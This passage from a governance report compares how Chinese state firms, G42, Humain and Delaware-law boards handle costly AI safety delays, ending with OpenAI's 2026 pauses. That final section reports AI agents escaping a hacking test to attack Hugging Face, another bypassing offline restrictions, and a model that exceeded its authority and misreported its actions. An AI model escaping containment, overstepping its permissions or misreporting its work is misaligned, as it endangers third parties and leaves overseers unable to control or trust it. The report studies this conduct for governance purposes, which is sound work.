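Suppose China Telecom faces the decision in the standard example, with the amounts in yuan. The delay costs 200 million and avoids expected losses of 60 million for the company and 240 million for outsiders. The model has passed the official tests, and no internal rule requires the company to wait.

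If SASAC counts only the state's share of a loss, as Yunnan does, the 200 million becomes about 128 million. Subtracting the state's share of the 60 million leaves about 90 million. All these figures are above the threshold for a major loss, so the managers could not rely on an exemption like Yunnan's. Their defence would be that they broke no rule and acted out of social responsibility.

The state as a whole should prefer the delay. It would bear 128 million of the cost but avoid 38 million of its own expected loss and 240 million of harm to the public, a net gain of about 150 million. The Party committee could record this reasoning. Its support would protect the managers better than any clause in the liability rules, because an investigator who criticised the managers would also have to criticise the committee.

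Without that support, the managers' personal interests favor release. If they wait, the loss is certain, and an investigator may blame them for it. If they release the model, there is a 98% chance that no incident occurs. Suppose that they would certainly be blamed for an incident, and that the penalty would be the same as for the delay, since the pay deductions stop rising once a loss is major. Waiting is then safer for them only if the chance of blame for the delay is below 2%. If an incident would be five times worse for them, because it brought dismissal or prosecution, the threshold rises to 10%.

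If a rule required the delay, waiting would carry almost no risk of blame, and a release would be a breach even if no incident followed. SASAC could achieve much the same by not counting documented safety delays against managers when it judges them on revenue targets.

Zhipu's directors could delay with less personal risk, because SASAC cannot cut their pay or ban them from office. A shareholder could bring a derivative suit after holding 1% of the shares for 180 days, but would have to show that the directors had broken the law, the company's articles or their duties. Chinese statutes contain no express business judgment rule, though courts have often applied similar reasoning. Directors who had read the safety report and explained why the delay served the company would have a good defence.

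For Zhipu, the difficulty would be commercial. Its revenue was about 312 million yuan in 2024 and has grown quickly since, but a delay costing 200 million yuan would still hurt it far more than China Telecom, which takes in that amount in under four hours. China Telecom can easily afford the delay, but its managers might be held personally liable for the loss, a risk that is smaller for Zhipu's managers.

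## The Gulf: G42 and Humain

Chinese officials supervise state companies from outside the boardroom, whereas senior officials chair the two best-known developers in the Gulf. The deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi chairs G42, and the Saudi prime minister chairs Humain. Both companies build data centres and sell cloud computing and AI models. Each has developed an Arabic language model, Jais at G42 and ALLaM at Humain.

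### Owners and directors

G42 does not publish a full list of its shareholders. Press reports generally say that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, controls the company and that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund, owns shares in it. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* calls Microsoft a minority shareholder. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested in 2021 and received a board seat.

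Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up Humain in May 2025 and described it at the launch as a company the fund owned (PIF, 2025). Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* reports that the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% on 1 November 2026, leaving the fund with 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that both shareholders will also contribute technology and staff.

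The table shows the directors the Media Office named at the end of 2025 and those HUMAIN listed before the Aramco deal closed.

| | G42 | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Sheikh Tahnoon, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, prime minister |
| Government officials | Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi | The ministers of communications and of the economy, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, two advisers at the Royal Court |
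| State funds and companies | Al Mubarak again, as head of Mubadala | The governor and two deputy governors of the PIF, the heads of Aramco and of Sanabil, an investment company the PIF owns |
| Others | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Egon Durban (Silver Lake), Peng Xiao (chief executive), Martin Edelman (general counsel) | Raghu Raghuram, former head of the American software company VMware |

According to Mubadala Capital, Al Mubarak also chairs the government agency that advises the president of the United Arab Emirates on strategic policy. Al Zaabi chaired Abu Dhabi's finance department when Silver Lake invested. In 2024 the emirate set up a council to make its AI policy, with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Xiao among its first members. So four of G42's seven named directors were helping to write the policy that applies to their company.

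At Humain, the overlap between the company, its owners and the state is nearly complete. The crown prince chairs Humain and, according to PIF's *Our leadership*, the fund that owns most of it. Humain's directors include the president of the Data and AI Authority, which sets the country's AI guidelines and originally developed ALLaM. Aramco is also a shareholder, but it adds little independence because the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, chairs Aramco. The Saudi state and the fund together own about 97.5% of Aramco, so private investors hold only a little over 1% of Humain through their Aramco shares.

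### How G42 decides on a release

G42, like Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, and it announced the resulting framework in February 2025 (G42, 2025). Two non-profits that work on AI risk, SaferAI in France and METR in the United States, helped write the framework.

The framework tracks two dangerous capabilities: helping someone develop a biological weapon, and automating cyberattacks. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. It tests models throughout development, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. These safeguards are of two kinds, each with four levels. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model. They begin with basic measures, add real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts at level 2, and require adversarial testing and a phased release at level 3. Security safeguards protect the model from theft.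 At level 1, G42 may publish the model for anyone to download. Level 3 requires encryption, and several people must agree before anyone gains access.

A release goes through several bodies, which G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes:

1. The business unit defines what the system is for and assesses its risks.
2. Independent teams test frontier and other high-risk models and record the results.
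3. A committee for frontier models and sensitive uses decides whether to approve the use.
4. A separate review committee, which covers all G42 companies, can ask for changes or more safeguards and "in extreme cases" halt a project.
5. The responsible AI team signs off on the project.

It is unclear which body prevails if they disagree. A business leader who expects to depart from the responsible AI policy can ask for approval in advance through the company's general risk-management procedure, and G42 sometimes grants temporary exceptions. These may be sensible for a minor paperwork requirement, but a manager facing a costly delay would also have a reason to apply for one. G42 does not name the person who decides or rule out exceptions for frontier models.

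All of these bodies consist of G42's own staff. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad named the four members of the original frontier committee, then called the Frontier AI Governance Board: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and Edelman, the general counsel. Edelman also sits on the company's board, so he could tell the other directors about a dangerous model. The formal route to the board is weaker. An executive council, which gets its authority from the chief executive, reports to the board on how responsible AI works within the group and can make recommendations, but no published rule requires a model to be referred to the board when it crosses a threshold.

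Outsiders have a limited role. G42 promises an annual external audit of whether it follows the framework, along with a transparency report. It also promises to seek outside advice on its tests, but only when it considers this appropriate.

### How the framework scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, and a firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

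G42 came third overall with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). On governance it came second with 38%, behind Anthropic's 49% and well above the median of 20%. Canada's Cohere came last on both, with 8% overall and 7% for governance. Mistral, like Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework that could be scored.

| Governance criterion | G42 | Highest score among the others |
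|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of managers | 90% | 25% (Meta) |
| External audit | 90% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Rules for deciding on a release | 75% | 75% (five companies) |
| Someone to challenge management | 50% | 50% (OpenAI and Nvidia) |
| Senior risk officer | 25% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Risk committee of the board | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
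| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |

G42 scored well on the criteria for management committees but poorly on the two that concern the power to overrule managers. This is roughly what one would expect at a company whose chairman is also a ruler, though most of the privately owned developers scored no better on those two.

The results may make G42 look better than it should, for two reasons. First, the researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework and led the work that produced the criteria. They disclose SaferAI's role in the framework, but a company that had help from its assessors is likely to meet more of their criteria. Second, they scored documents rather than conduct. G42 does not build frontier models, so it may never have had to apply the upper levels of its framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier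 to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42 has also not specified in detail its deployment safeguards for level 4, where the danger would be greatest.

None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. If G42's external auditor found that the company had ignored its own committee, the public might never learn of it.

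Humain does not appear to have published a safety framework. It was founded a year after the Seoul summit and has no policy among the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It may have good internal rules, but nobody outside the company can check whether it follows them.

### Courts, auditors and American chips

Saudi Arabia's 2022 Companies Law requires directors to act with care and loyalty, and it contains a business judgment rule. Shareholders who own at least 5% of a company can bring a derivative suit. Humain has only two shareholders, and the leaders of both sit on its board, so a suit over safety is close to impossible.

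The duties of G42's directors, and shareholders' power to enforce them, depend on where the parent company is registered. Its listed subsidiary Presight is in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own courts, English common law and a company statute modelled on Britain's. If the parent is there too, its directors must promote the company's success for all its shareholders and consider its effect on the community. Microsoft or Silver Lake could then ask the court for permission to bring a derivative suit. Both would be reluctant to sue a board that the deputy ruler chairs, especially Microsoft, whose investment the Abu Dhabi Media Office puts at $15.2 billion (most of it in data centres and operations in the Emirates, not in G42 shares).

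Microsoft has another remedy, because G42 signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible development of AI when Microsoft invested in it. Brad Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if it broke its promises. This makes Microsoft probably the most credible private check on either company, but Smith's two roles could conflict. He owes G42 loyalty as a director, and as Microsoft's president he would help decide whether to bring a claim against it.

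State auditors cover companies above a certain level of public ownership. Saudi Arabia's General Court of Audit has authority over companies in which the state holds at least 25%. If holdings through the PIF and Aramco count, Humain is far above the threshold. The auditor reports to the King, not to an elected parliament. In Abu Dhabi, the 2008 law that created the Accountability Authority set the threshold at half of the shares, though the emirate has since reorganised the authority. Outsiders cannot tell whether G42 qualifies, because they do not know how much of it the government owns. Shares that a member of the ruling family owns privately are presumably not government property, so a company chaired by the deputy ruler could still be outside the state auditors' authority.

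The US government is the strongest outside check on both companies, because they need advanced Nvidia chips that cannot be shipped to the Gulf without a licence from the US Commerce Department. In November 2025 the department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. US officials are mainly concerned that the chips, or access to them, might reach China. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to reassure them.

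These conditions protect the hardware, and probably also the models stored on it. Nothing published about them indicates that either company must test a model for dangerous capabilities or withhold one that fails. Still, the US government could stop future deliveries after a serious incident, and no court or auditor in the Gulf could impose a comparable penalty.

### Whether a sovereign owner can wait

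The case for this kind of state ownership is that rich, long-term owners can absorb the losses that caution can cause. Humain has no listed shares whose price would fall on news of a delay. A loss of $200 million is less than 8% of the cash that Aramco is putting in during 2026, and far less than either shareholder could spend. The owners also set their own goals, so they can put safety ahead of this year's revenue without fearing the kind of investigation a Chinese manager might face.

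However, EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Humain intends to sign up customers and use their contracts to attract debt and outside investors, which would reduce its reliance on its shareholders. Lenders expect payment on fixed dates however patient the owner is. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because most of the borrowing is for data centres, which can earn money while a model is delayed. National ambition may create more pressure. Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 and to become a global exporter of AI, and executives who answer to the crown prince will not want to tell him that the flagship model is late.

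That reluctance is the main problem with the overlap between owner, chairman and government. A prime minister who is also the chairman can order a delay faster than anyone in Ottawa or Washington could, and he has good reason to avoid a national embarrassment, but he has to learn about the danger first. At General Motors, the warnings never reached the directors, even though those directors were not ministers or princes. An engineer at Humain who thinks the chief executive is wrong cannot get around the board by turning to the majority shareholder, the data authority or the government, because board members run all three. G42 has an anonymous hotline run by an outside firm, and directors from Microsoft and Silver Lake who do not owe their careers to Abu Dhabi. Humain would gain more from a few independent directors and a published reporting channel than from more capital.

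### The three-month delay in the Gulf

Suppose each company faces the decision in the standard example. The delay costs $200 million and avoids expected losses of $60 million for the company and $240 million for outsiders.

At Humain, the state bears almost the whole cost of delay. If it counts everyone's losses, its threshold for delay is close to society's 1.3%, unlike the threshold of a government with a small stake.

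The result depends on where the outsiders live. The delay leaves the company $140 million worse off, so a government that ignores harm abroad will wait only if at least 58% of the harm to outsiders (140 divided by 240) would fall within its borders. Most victims of a cyberattack using an exported model could easily be abroad. This applies to any government, but it matters more for a country of about 35 million people that hopes to sell its models worldwide.

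American export controls would make Humain take some of the foreign harm into account. If an incident led Washington to suspend chip deliveries, and this cost Humain a further $4 billion (an invented figure), the company's own loss would rise from $3 billion to $7 billion. Considering only its own losses, the company would then do better to wait if the risk were above 2.9%, down from 6.7%. At a risk of 2%, releasing would still be better for the company, but by only $60 million.

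If Humain's board decided to release a model, nobody would have a practical way to challenge the decision before the release. Nobody would be likely to sue the directors afterwards either, whether they released the model or withheld it.

At G42, the decision would probably start below the board. If the weakness concerned cyberattacks, the framework would call for stronger safeguards before release, and the review committee could halt the project until the safeguards were ready. If it concerned manipulation, which the framework does not yet track, the committee would have to rely on its general power to stop unacceptable risks. The head of the business unit, facing the loss of $200 million in revenue, could ask for an exception, and the chief executive or the board could presumably grant it.

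Microsoft and Silver Lake, like the other shareholders, would lose money by waiting. Microsoft might still prefer to wait, because an incident at G42 would damage its reputation and its standing in Washington. Smith could properly argue that G42 should delay because it needs Microsoft's cooperation and American chips. If the board released the model anyway, the external auditor could later check whether the committees had approved the release and whether anyone had granted an exception. At Humain, an outsider might not even learn that the safety team had asked for three more months.

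## Blue Bell and Boeing: when courts hold directors to account for safety

Nobody is likely to sue Humain's directors over a dangerous model. Shareholders did sue the directors of Boeing and Blue Bell, a Texan ice cream maker, after the companies' products killed people. Neither company belonged to a state. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* describes Blue Bell as privately held, and Boeing is publicly traded.

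The two cases matter for AI because Delaware courts decided them under Delaware law, which also governs the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other AI companies.

### Two ways to fail at oversight

The oversight duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 1996 the judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little beyond new compliance rules, because he thought their claim was weak. He called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reasonable system for bringing problems to their attention.

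The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines after its employees broke the rules against money laundering. The court held that directors can breach the duty in two ways:

- They set up no system at all for reporting risks to the board.
- They have a system, but consciously fail to monitor it or ignore its warnings.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. The bank's board had put considerable resources into compliance and received regular reports on it. The court therefore dismissed the claim, even though the compliance system had failed.

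### Blue Bell's missing reports

In 2019 the same court let an oversight claim go ahead. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) sets out the allegations of a shareholder, Jack Marchand, which the court had to accept as true at that stage.

From 2009, health inspectors found dripping condensation and other hygiene failures at Blue Bell's plants. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Management knew about these results, but the board's minutes for 2014 do not mention listeria. Their only reference to sanitation is an executive's statement that an outside audit had gone well.

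On 13 February 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The directors first heard about the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall, and left the response to management. A month later, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. Blue Bell recalled all its products on 20 April. Eight people had fallen ill, and three of them died. The company closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and nearly ran out of cash.

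Marchand had used his right as a shareholder to obtain the company's records. According to Strine, they supported six allegations about the period before the outbreak:

- No board committee dealt with food safety.
- No rule required management to report to the board on it.
- The board had no schedule for discussing it.
- Management received warnings that it did not pass on.
- The board heard some good news about food safety but not the important bad news.
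- The minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject.

A lower court had dismissed the claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety manuals, inspections and outside audits, so Marchand was really complaining that the system worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because all of these operated below the board. Complying with food regulations showed at most that managers were following routine rules. The directors also argued that management regularly briefed them on operations, but Strine replied that managers discuss operations at almost any board meeting. For a company that sold little besides ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the board had to make some effort of its own to monitor it.

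This standard is easy to meet. The court let directors design whatever system suited the company, and it did not ask whether a better one would have prevented the deaths. General Motors' directors had escaped a similar claim because their company had a reporting system, though a poor one.

Governments that finance developers can also learn from the rescue of Blue Bell, where a powerful investor could not make a basic reform last. An investment fund lent the company money, paid $100 million for the right to buy 42% of it, and obtained a board seat with a third of the votes. The fund's nominee persuaded the board to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, but the board reversed the decision when the chief executive, who held both, threatened to resign. The fund had far more power in the boardroom than Canada is likely to have at Cohere.

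### Boeing before and after the first crash

Boeing's 737 MAX was an older design with larger engines, which tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software to push the nose back down, but the software relied on a single sensor that could fail. The software caused two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed shareholders to sue the directors for lacking a reporting system and for ignoring warnings. Her account of the facts also comes from the shareholders' allegations and the company's records.

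The board approved the plane in August 2011. The directors asked about schedules, engine options and the penalties in customer contracts. According to three people who were present, none asked how the larger engines would affect safety. None of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. Engineers could take concerns to an internal safety review board, but it had no channel to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior factory manager warned his superiors that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane, but the directors never heard about the warning.

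After the first crash, in Indonesia, the chief executive took a week to write to the board. He said the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, soon estimated that without a fix the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, but management did not brief the board on the danger.

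Boeing's directors held their first call about the crash on 23 November 2018, nearly four weeks later. Attendance was optional, and there are no minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash and focused mainly on getting production back on schedule. In February they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March. At the end of April, the board discussed the 737 MAX for more than two hours and examined the software critically for the first time.

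Zurn found nearly the same gaps as at Blue Bell, and inferred from them that the directors had knowingly neglected their duty. She also relied on directors' own statements. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality. He reminded a fellow director, David Calhoun, that every board meeting began with product safety at a medical-device company where both had been directors. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Neither claim was true, and Zurn concluded that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have been doing.

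This direct evidence is weaker than Zurn makes it sound. Both men spoke after the second crash, and a director who saw in March 2019 that the board should have been discussing safety may not have known it a year earlier. Collins also wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic problem with quality. The evidence is stronger for the months between the crashes, because newspapers had reported the software's role by then and the directors did not need an internal system to warn them.

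Boeing's directors argued that they had monitored the FAA's certification of the plane. Vice Chancellor Zurn answered that they had done so to track the schedule, not to check whether the plane was safe. An AI developer's board could have the same problem if it relied on a government test. A pass shows that the model met the regulator's standard, but not that anyone told the directors about other weaknesses.

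Zurn dismissed a separate claim over the chief executive's departure. The board had let him leave with about $38.6 million in shares that he could have lost if it had fired him for misconduct. The business judgment rule protected the directors because they could reasonably think that a quiet exit would spare the company further damage. The shareholders had more success challenging the board's inaction than its decisions.

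### Settlements without a verdict

Both courts decided only whether the allegations, if true, were strong enough for the case to continue, not whether the directors had broken their duties. Shareholders would still have had to prove the allegations at trial, but both cases settled first.

Blue Bell's case ended in 2020 with a $60 million payment. In November 2021 the Boeing directors' insurers agreed to pay the company $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. A commentary on JD Supra suggests that Zurn's harsh wording may have encouraged Boeing to settle. *Boeing board members will have to face lawsuit over 737 Max crashes* (Feeley and Johnsson, 2021) puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of that cost.

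The money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to seek compensation separately. Oversight claims therefore do not make directors treat outsiders' losses as their own.

The lead plaintiffs were public pension funds from New York State and Colorado. The New York fund held about 1.2 million Boeing shares, roughly 0.2% of the company. A public investor can evidently hold directors to account with a tiny stake and no board seat, but only after harm has happened.

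Suits like these became harder to build in March 2025, when Delaware changed its law so that shareholders can normally obtain only formal records, such as minutes and the papers directors receive for meetings. Emails like Collins's would now be much harder to get before filing a claim.

### SolarWinds and the limits of the duty

In 2020 hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, which is about as important to a software company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. According to the complaint, two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but neither reported on it to the full board in the two years or so before the attack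 was discovered.

In September 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the SolarWinds case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Decision on Caremark Liability for Cybersecurity Failure* (2022) reports that the shareholders had not shown in enough detail why they should be allowed to sue without first asking the board to do so. The judge, Sam Glasscock, thought the committees had done a poor job but saw no bad faith. The shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law, and criminals from outside had caused the harm. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023 for the same reasons, according to SC Media (2023).

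Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that oversight claims which had survived dismissal generally involved violations of laws or regulations. This pattern follows from the business judgment rule, which leaves directors free to take lawful risks but not to break the law. Citigroup's directors won for similar reasons in 2009, after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages.

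This was until recently a strong defence for AI developers. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the directors could say that they had misjudged a business risk and that someone else had committed the crime. Glasscock did not rule out liability for business risks, but he suggested that it would take an extreme case.

### What the state AI laws change

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

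The duty that matters most for directors is the company's duty to comply with its framework. A developer that skips a promised safety test now violates California law, whereas before 2026 it only broke a promise. Shareholders can cite the violation in a Delaware oversight claim. A board that has no way to learn whether the company follows its framework starts to look more like Blue Bell's board than SolarWinds'.

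SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with the directors at least once a quarter. The Boeing manager's warning would have reached the board under such a rule. Directors will therefore find it harder to say that they did not know about a danger, and shareholders may find it easier to show that the directors ignored a warning.

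New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on large developers, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Like the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 matters to boards because once a developer is subject to its requirements, ignoring them is a breach of law rather than a business risk.

A weakness of these laws is that developers write many of the rules that bind them. SB 53 does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, so a vague framework is safer for directors than a precise one. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "consider" test results. Congress could also override the state laws, which would let directors rely more on the SolarWinds defence.

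No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee a dangerous AI model. Most shareholder suits about AI have accused companies of exaggerating what their systems could do. The closest recent case involved Meta, which builds AI models but faced the claim over privacy at Facebook. Shareholders alleged that its directors had let the company violate a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day. They later disclosed that the settlement was for $190 million. The FTC agreement was legally binding, so the case fits the pattern of claims about lawbreaking.

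Meson, a corporate lawyer writing on The D&O Diary, argues that the oversight duty already applies to companies that use AI in central parts of their business, such as deciding who gets a loan. The argument is stronger for AI developers, because they depend on their models about as much as Blue Bell did on ice cream. Meson adds that directors do not have to understand how a model works, as long as they set up and supervise a sensible process. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers have owed the same duty within their own areas, so a head of safety who hid a bad test result could also face a claim.

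### The three-month delay in Delaware

Suppose a Delaware company must decide whether to delay, as in the standard example. The delay would cost $200 million and remove a 2% risk of an incident that would cost the company $3 billion and outsiders $12 billion.

If the board waits and records its reasons, a suit against it would almost certainly fail. The directors received a warning and acted on it, as the oversight duty requires. A shareholder who challenged the delay as a bad decision would need evidence of something like a conflict of interest to overcome the business judgment rule.

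The record matters because courts can draw inferences from what it leaves out. Boeing gave its shareholders more than 630,000 pages, and Zurn inferred that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from those pages did not exist. The law firm Weil (2021) concluded that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders. But a good record will not protect every decision. Boeing's board formally recorded its decision to delay an investigation, and Zurn counted that against it. The minutes of a safety delay should show what the company will fix during the three months and who will report back.

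If the board releases the model and the incident happens, the result depends on what the directors knew and did beforehand.

| Before the release | Closest case | Likely result of an oversight claim |
|---|---|---|
| The board read the safety report, questioned its authors and broke no law | *Stone v. Ritter* | Dismissed |
| A committee was responsible for model safety but rarely reported to the board, and the company broke no law | SolarWinds | Probably dismissed |
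| Nobody on the board was responsible for model safety, and the report stayed with management | Blue Bell | Probably survives, especially if the release broke a safety law |
| The model had already caused one serious incident, and the board accepted management's assurances | Boeing | Probably survives |
| The board knew that the company's framework required the fix and released anyway | Massey Energy | Very likely survives |

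Massey Energy was a coal company that repeatedly violated mine-safety laws before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Strine, then a lower-court judge, wrote the following year that a claim against its directors would probably survive dismissal, because directors may not choose to break the law even if they believe it is profitable. In the standard example, breaking the framework would appear profitable, because it could bring a fine of $1 million while the release leaves the company $140 million better off on average. The directors could still face a claim for the company's $3 billion loss.

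That claim is a smaller threat than it sounds. If shareholders recovered the same share of the loss as in Boeing's case, they would get about $36 million. With a 2% chance of an incident, the expected payment is about $700,000, which insurers would probably cover. Directors can avoid even this risk without delaying the model if they read the report and follow the framework, but that would not make the people who stand to lose the $12 billion any safer.

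## OpenAI's safety delays in 2026

Shareholders mostly sue boards that ignored a danger, so court records contain little about how a company decides to wait. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provides better evidence. Between 7 August and 28 September 2026, it halted or paused work on its most advanced models three times and then shelved a release. OpenAI is a private laboratory with no US government ownership, but it explained its August decisions in dated posts, and no state-backed developer appears to have described a safety delay in comparable detail. Two state attorneys general have also obtained conditions on how OpenAI's directors make safety decisions, without owning shares in the company.

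### Four decisions in eight weeks

In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

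| Decision | Trigger | Known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to work on the Astra model that fell short of new security rules, 7 August | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | No figure | Work resumed as each project met the rules |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with the largest run on hold for longer, disclosed 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | "Great cost and delays", no figure | New safeguards; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
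| Stop to training, testing and tool use with the most capable models, disclosed 25 September | An agent's escape onto the internet on 20 September | No figure | OpenAI made it conditional on further precautions |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Tests in which the model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | The planned October launch | No new date in the September reports |

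Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached this level. It stopped the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

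On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI did not say when the pause began or estimate the lost revenue, but it estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but that figure does not cover the pause.

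OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), 27 days after announcing the first halt.

The published case for ending the delay rested mostly on OpenAI's own tests. In one, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and left other systems within reach as a temptation. With its usual safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In simulations by the British government's AI Security Institute, however, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a software supplier, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1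 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differ, so both results can be right. A reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI had the institute's result when it released the model.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, Mint reports. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that set off its most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was such an alert, staff missed that deadline. The response was still far better than in May, when a team noticed agents communicating but did not understand what it meant until much later.

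*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. A different model had escaped eight days earlier. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Customers would have liked that persistence, but it also makes a model more likely to go beyond what its user allowed.

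OpenAI could not count on its rivals to wait too. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim was bold because Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

### Who decided

OpenAI used "we" throughout its posts and never named the person or body that made a decision. According to the business writer Alex Goryachev's summary of the Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company's leadership then decides what to do, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. The leadership therefore probably made the August decisions. OpenAI's posts and the accounts by Mint and Rai do not mention a board vote or a committee order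 for any of the four delays.

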